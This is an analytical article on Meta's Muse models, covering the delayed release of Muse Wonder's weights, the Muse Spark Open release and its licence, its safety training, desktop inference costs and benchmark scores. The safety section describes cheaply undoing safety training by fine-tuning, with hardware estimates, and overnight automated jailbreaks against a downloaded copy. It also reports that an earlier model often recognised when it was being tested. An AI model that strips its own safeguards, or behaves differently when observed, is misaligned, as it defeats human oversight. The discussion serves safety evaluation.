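If competition is the main obstacle, it should matter less once Meta has a stronger model to sell. Wang's wording also suggests this, because Muse Wonder will not always be among Meta's most powerful models.

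Meta followed this course with Muse Spark 1.2, publishing the weights of an open version 43 days after replacing the model. It has not yet done so with version 1.3, which Muse Wonder replaced as Meta's best model on 12 October. Wang may also count 1.3 among the "most powerful models", since he did not say how many models the phrase covers.

Competition from other open models could also affect Meta's decision. If a Chinese developer released an open model as good as Muse Wonder, Meta would protect very little by keeping its own weights private. There was little such pressure in mid-October. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, wondered why Moonshot had released nothing new since Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Zhipu nothing since GLM-5.3 on 18 August.

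Safety concerns make it harder to predict when Meta could release the weights. Waiting helps somewhat against cyberattacks, because security teams can use the hosted Muse Wonder to fix flaws before attackers can download it.

Waiting would do much less to reduce the risk from biological weapons. Meta would have to build safeguards that survive retraining, or remove the dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that restoring it would take expert work. The framework's retraining tests could also be harder to pass with a larger model, which may need fewer new examples to learn a dangerous subject.

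Meta could publish the weights soon after replacing Muse Wonder if competition was the real obstacle, but having a better model would make no difference if the obstacle was biological risk. Meta could also publish a weaker version with extra safety training, as it did with Muse Spark 1.2, though someone with enough skill and hardware might recover much of the capability Meta had removed.

### The models after Muse Wonder

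As of early December 2026, neither Wang nor Zuckerberg is known to have promised the Muse Wonder weights since the October statement, and no name or date for a larger successor is publicly known. Meta calls Muse Wonder "the next step on our scaling ladder", which implies that it plans further steps. It should have the computing power for them, because Cheeky Pint's introduction to the October interview described Meta's AI infrastructure as growing past five gigawatts, several times the size of Prometheus.

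Meta plans to use Muse Wonder to develop smaller, specialised models that it can offer to all users of the Muse agent, including non-subscribers. It has not said how it will do this, but distillation would be an obvious choice, since Meta made Muse Glimmer that way.

Meta did not say whether the public would be able to download the specialised models. Publishing the weights of a small one would give outsiders some of Muse Wonder's ability, and Meta would lose fewer sales than if it released the full model. The small model would also be easier to test, because Meta could leave out subjects that a shopping or scheduling agent doesn't need, such as advanced virology.

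## Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026 under a restricted licence

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, three days after it launched Muse Wonder as a closed model. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token, and can accept up to a million tokens at once. It handles text, images, audio and video, while Muse Glimmer handles only text and images.

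Cloud services offer the weights, and people can also download them from Hugging Face, where the page is gated, according to Mixpeek, which sells software for searching video and other media. People have to log in and accept the publisher's conditions before they can download a gated model, so Meta can see which accounts took a copy. It has no such record for copies that other people pass on. For example, Unsloth offers compressed copies under the same licence on a separate download page, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*.

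### The promised version of Muse Spark 1.2

In its announcement, Meta did not say which version of Muse Spark the model came from, but PyTorch and Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, both identified it as version 1.2. Muse Spark Open therefore fulfils Wang's August promise of "a version of" 1.2. Zuckerberg had promised the weights of 1.2 itself, which Meta has not quite delivered, because the weights behind its API are still private.

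The open model also seems to be weaker. It scored 76.4 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests coding in a terminal, compared with the 82.9 percent Meta had reported for version 1.2. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had 89 tasks, so if 2.1 is about as long, the open model solved roughly six fewer. The extra safety training may explain some of this, because a more cautious model might refuse the test's few security exercises, such as recovering the password of a locked archive. But Meta ran version 1.2 at the xhigh reasoning setting, and if it gave the open model less time or different tools, the difference in ability could be smaller than the difference in scores.

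Muse Spark 1.3, which has the same base model, scored 88.8 percent on this test at its max setting, about 12 points higher than Muse Spark Open. Anyone who downloads Muse Spark Open still has the same starting point for further training.

Meta had trained version 1.2 to work with Muse Code, its coding tool, and has shown that the two can work together without Meta's servers. It ran Muse Code with Muse Spark Open on a pair of desktop computers and had the model fix bugs in Ice Cubes, an app for the social network Mastodon, and add features to it. In another trial, the model went through video footage frame by frame in the editing program DaVinci Resolve and cropped the best shots to a vertical format. Meta gave no success rate for either kind of work.

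### What the Muse Model License allows

Meta wrote a new licence for the model, and Riley reports its main terms. Developers pay nothing to adapt the model or to ship it inside their own software. A company needs a separate agreement with Meta if it sells the model as a hosted service and has had more than $20 million in gross revenue over a 12-month period.

This clause fits Zuckerberg's 2024 aim of getting a share of the money from cloud companies much better than Llama's 700-million-user limit did. It applies only to companies that resell the model, and any established cloud company passed its size threshold long ago.

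For example, a start-up with $3 million in revenue could sell access to Muse Spark Open without asking Meta, but a cloud company with $500 million would have to ask, even if hosting this model brought in only a small part of that revenue. A bank could run the model on its own machines for its own staff, because it would not be selling access.

Some products will be harder to classify. For example, a software company with $50 million in revenue might sell a writing assistant that runs on its own copy of the model. If the assistant adds many features of its own, the company is shipping the model inside its software. But if the assistant passes customers' requests to the model almost unchanged, Meta could argue that the company is selling a hosted model.

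Products built on the model must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open", and the licence bans military and critical infrastructure uses. Llama's terms had similar bans, but the infrastructure ban is in tension with Zuckerberg's argument that wide access lets defenders find and fix weaknesses. The operators of power grids and water systems are among the defenders who most need to do that. An electric company that wanted to search its control software for flaws would first have to ask a lawyer whether the ban covers such work.

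Chinese developers have often used less restrictive licences. DeepSeek released its main models of early 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with a model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot released Kimi K2, the 2025 predecessor of Kimi K3, under a modified MIT licence. That licence also has a $20 million threshold, but it applies to monthly revenue, and a company that exceeds it only has to display the model's name.

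| Model | Who needs a separate agreement | Label | Banned uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users before release | "Built with Llama" | A long list, including military uses and critical infrastructure |
| Muse Glimmer | Nobody | None | None |
| Muse Spark Open | Companies that sell hosted access and have over $20 million in revenue in 12 months | "Built with Muse Spark Open" | Include military uses and critical infrastructure |
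| Kimi K2 | Nobody | "Kimi K2", for products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | None |
| DeepSeek's main models of early 2025 | Nobody | None | None |

A hosting company choosing between models of similar quality has a reason to prefer one licensed on the terms Chinese labs use, because it would not have to negotiate with Meta, a competitor that sells its own API. Most developers will not notice the difference, because they can adapt Muse Spark Open and sell products containing it without paying Meta, and can run it themselves or use a company that already hosts it.

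The hosting clause almost certainly disqualifies the model from the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act. The clause also conflicts with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, as do the bans on particular fields of work.

### Safety training and the release thresholds

Meta said that after the extra safety training, the results "demonstrate strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and the model met the scaling framework's thresholds for release. Meta put detailed results in the model card, the technical description that accompanies the download, and promised a full evaluation report "soon". The announcement gives no risk level or test scores.

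Meta therefore published the weights before the full report, so outside experts could not check its analysis while Meta could still withhold the model.

It isn't clear how the model passed. Meta had rated both the first Muse Spark and version 1.1 high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, which under the April framework meant restricting access to the weights. Muse Spark Open comes from a slightly stronger model than 1.1, and an attacker can try to reverse its safety training by retraining it.

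Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish demonstrated the problem on one of Meta's own models in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, published in 2023. With one processor and less than $200, they cut the model's refusals of harmful requests to about 1 percent. Muse Spark Open is almost 12 times as large, but a copy compressed to about 4 bits per weight takes up roughly 490 gigabytes, which fits in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a single server with eight H100 processors. Someone who rented one could probably train a small set of extra weights on top of the compressed copy. The hardware would therefore not be much of an obstacle, though Meta may have made its safety training harder to undo than it was in 2023.

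Meta may have found safety training that survives this kind of attack, or removed so much biological knowledge that only an expert could restore it. Either would be an important advance that Meta would have had good reason to describe in the announcement. But PyTorch's post says only that the training makes the model "more robust against misuse" when it runs without guardrails, which sounds more like ordinary refusal training.

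Meta may instead have decided that Muse Spark Open added little to what people could already download, as it had argued for Glimmer in August. Kimi K3's biology scores would support that argument. The April rules did not allow it, but the framework had a new name by October, and Meta may have changed its contents too.

That is the most likely explanation, though it is an inference from how Meta treated Glimmer. If it is right, the release probably added little to the danger from models already online, and the extra safety training mattered less to the decision than the announcement suggests. The best evidence would be the model's score on realistic biological tasks after Meta had trained it to stop refusing. Meta should have that score if it followed its own rules for open releases.

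Refusal rates would be less informative. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* described the first model as susceptible to adaptive jailbreaks, in which an attacker changes approach after each refusal. Someone who tried this on Meta's hosted service might lose their account, but with a downloaded copy they could run a program overnight that tries thousands of approaches without anyone noticing.

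Publishing the weights also helps safety research, as Meta argues. Researchers could use them to follow up Apollo Research's finding that the first Muse Spark often recognised tests. With only API access, researchers can read what a model writes about being in a test. With the weights, they can also look inside the network for activity that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress it and see whether the model then behaves worse. That would help show how far to trust Meta's other safety results, at least for this model.

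No outside safety evaluation of Muse Spark Open is publicly known as of early December 2026. Outside researchers don't need Meta's permission to do one, although the model's size makes it expensive for a small group.

### Running the model on desktop computers

Meta ran the model on two Mac Studio computers, which have up to 1,024 gigabytes of memory between them. That is too little to hold the weights at their original 16 bits each. At 8 bits the weights take up 816 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the text the model is working on. At 4 bits they should take up 408 gigabytes and fit on one machine.

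In practice, the 4-bit version is larger: Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) puts it at about 493 gigabytes. It uses Nvidia's NVFP4 format, in which every 16 weights share an 8-bit scaling factor, so each weight takes 4.5 bits and the whole model about 459 gigabytes. The other 34 or so probably come from parts of the network that Apple kept at higher precision. A single Mac Studio has 512 gigabytes of memory, which leaves too little room for intermediate results, so even the compressed model needs two machines.

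Memory also limits how fast the model can generate text, because the chip has to read the active weights again for each token. At 8 bits per weight and a memory read speed of 1.2 terabytes per second, each read takes 35 milliseconds, so one chip can't produce more than about 29 tokens per second, however fast it does the arithmetic.

A second machine does not necessarily raise that limit. The simplest way to divide the work is to put the first half of the model's layers on one computer and the second half on another. For each token, the first computer reads its share of the weights and passes its result to the second, which then reads its own share. Only one computer is reading at any moment, so together they are no faster than a single chip with enough memory.

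The other method puts a slice of every layer on each machine, so both read at once. This doubles the limit, but the machines have to exchange results many times for each token. Apple's software does this over Thunderbolt cables by letting one computer access another's memory directly.

| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Data read per token | Limit with machines reading in turn | Limit with both reading at once |
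|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,632 GB | 84 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| 8 | 816 GB | 42 GB | 29 tokens/s | 57 tokens/s |
| 4, in theory | 408 GB | 21 GB | 57 tokens/s | 114 tokens/s |
| 4, as Apple ran it | 493 GB | About 25 GB | 47 tokens/s | 95 tokens/s |

Apple measured just over 36 tokens per second with four Mac Studios sharing every layer, roughly a fifth of the four-machine limit of about 190. Exchanging results between the machines probably accounts for much of the loss. The machines must also read the stored results for the earlier text, which was 8,192 tokens long in this test. If Apple kept the most frequently used layers at higher precision, the machines would read more data per token than the table assumes.

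Thirty-six tokens per second is faster than most people read, so it is comfortable for a conversation. An agent may write much more than anyone will read. The large programming job used earlier as an example, with 2 million output tokens, would take more than 15 hours on the four machines, plus the time to process 10 million tokens of input. (An agent that wrote several answers at once could finish sooner.)

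Running the model at home doesn't save money either. Apple measured a peak of about 300 watts for one Mac Studio running smaller models. At that rate, four machines would use about 18 kilowatt-hours in 15 hours, which would cost around $3 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Meta's standard price for the same output from version 1.2 was $8.50, but customers who let Meta train on their data paid only 40 cents. The electricity would cost more than seven times that lower price, before counting the price of four computers. People who run the model themselves are paying for privacy, or for a model that nobody else can change or switch off.

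Companies that host the model can run it more cheaply because they serve many customers at once and can process several requests each time they read the weights. Meta also supplied faster versions of some of the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor. According to PyTorch, these ran between 1.03 and 3.95 times as fast as hand-written ones on Nvidia's GB300, but the whole model ran only 3 percent faster on AMD's MI350. Both results can be true because speeding up an operation that takes 4 percent of the total time can reduce that total by at most 4 percent.

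### Scores against Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8

Riley reports that in Meta's own benchmark table, Kimi K3 led Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 85 percent, and GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 also beat Muse Spark Open's 76.4 percent. The hosted version 1.2 had earlier scored 82.9 percent, about two points below Kimi K3, so whatever lowered the open model's result accounts for most of the gap between it and Kimi K3.

Muse Spark Open did better with tools, scoring 89.2 on MCP-Atlas, the highest score in Meta's table. The test's tasks, such as finding and combining information from several services, are described in ordinary language without naming the tools needed. The model has to choose from 220 tools on 36 live servers and call them in the right order. An office assistant needs this skill more than expert programming.

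Meta's claim that the model matched the leading Chinese models, and in some cases beat them, is therefore a fair description of mixed results, but it does not show that Muse Spark Open was as good overall. The hosted version 1.2 already trailed all three Chinese models on the Intelligence Index in September, and the Terminal-Bench result gives no reason to think the open version would have scored higher.

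Riley wrote that Chinese open models were stronger at coding, though PyTorch's post describes Muse Spark Open as "coding-optimized". Kimi K3 was probably a better choice for a developer who mainly wanted a free programming model. Muse Spark Open was more attractive for agents that use many tools, and for companies whose rules or customers exclude Chinese models.

### The most capable American open-weight model

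Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable US open-weight model to date. Its comparison table included two American rivals, Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. On JobBench, a test of agents, Muse Spark Open scored 61.8, Inkling 31.1 and Nemotron 27.2. Meta chose the tests, but a favourable reasoning setting or luck with the questions would probably not explain so large a lead alone.

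The claim was probably true in October, though it was easier to make because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their strongest models closed, as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder.

Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, an article from The Rundown AI, reports that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's coding test. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent but cost ten times as much. Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

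Two days later, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka compared open and closed models using Artificial Analysis scores and identified Ergo as the best American open-weight model. By that measure, Muse Spark Open held that position for 47 days. Meta's October claim was not wrong, because it said "to date", but it no longer holds in December.

Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and Ergo about six months behind. These lags depend on both the difference in scores and how fast the closed models are improving. If the best closed model gains two points a month, an open model six points behind lags by three months; at four points a month, it lags by six weeks.

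Meta's release schedule adds to the American lag. Muse Spark Open came out more than two months after version 1.2, so it would have been that far behind even if 1.2 had matched the best closed models in August.

The gap can be wider for particular abilities. The day after Muse Spark Open came out, the research group Epoch AI published *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which estimated a lag of more than half a year in cybersecurity. That lag gives security teams time to use closed models to fix flaws before open models catch up.
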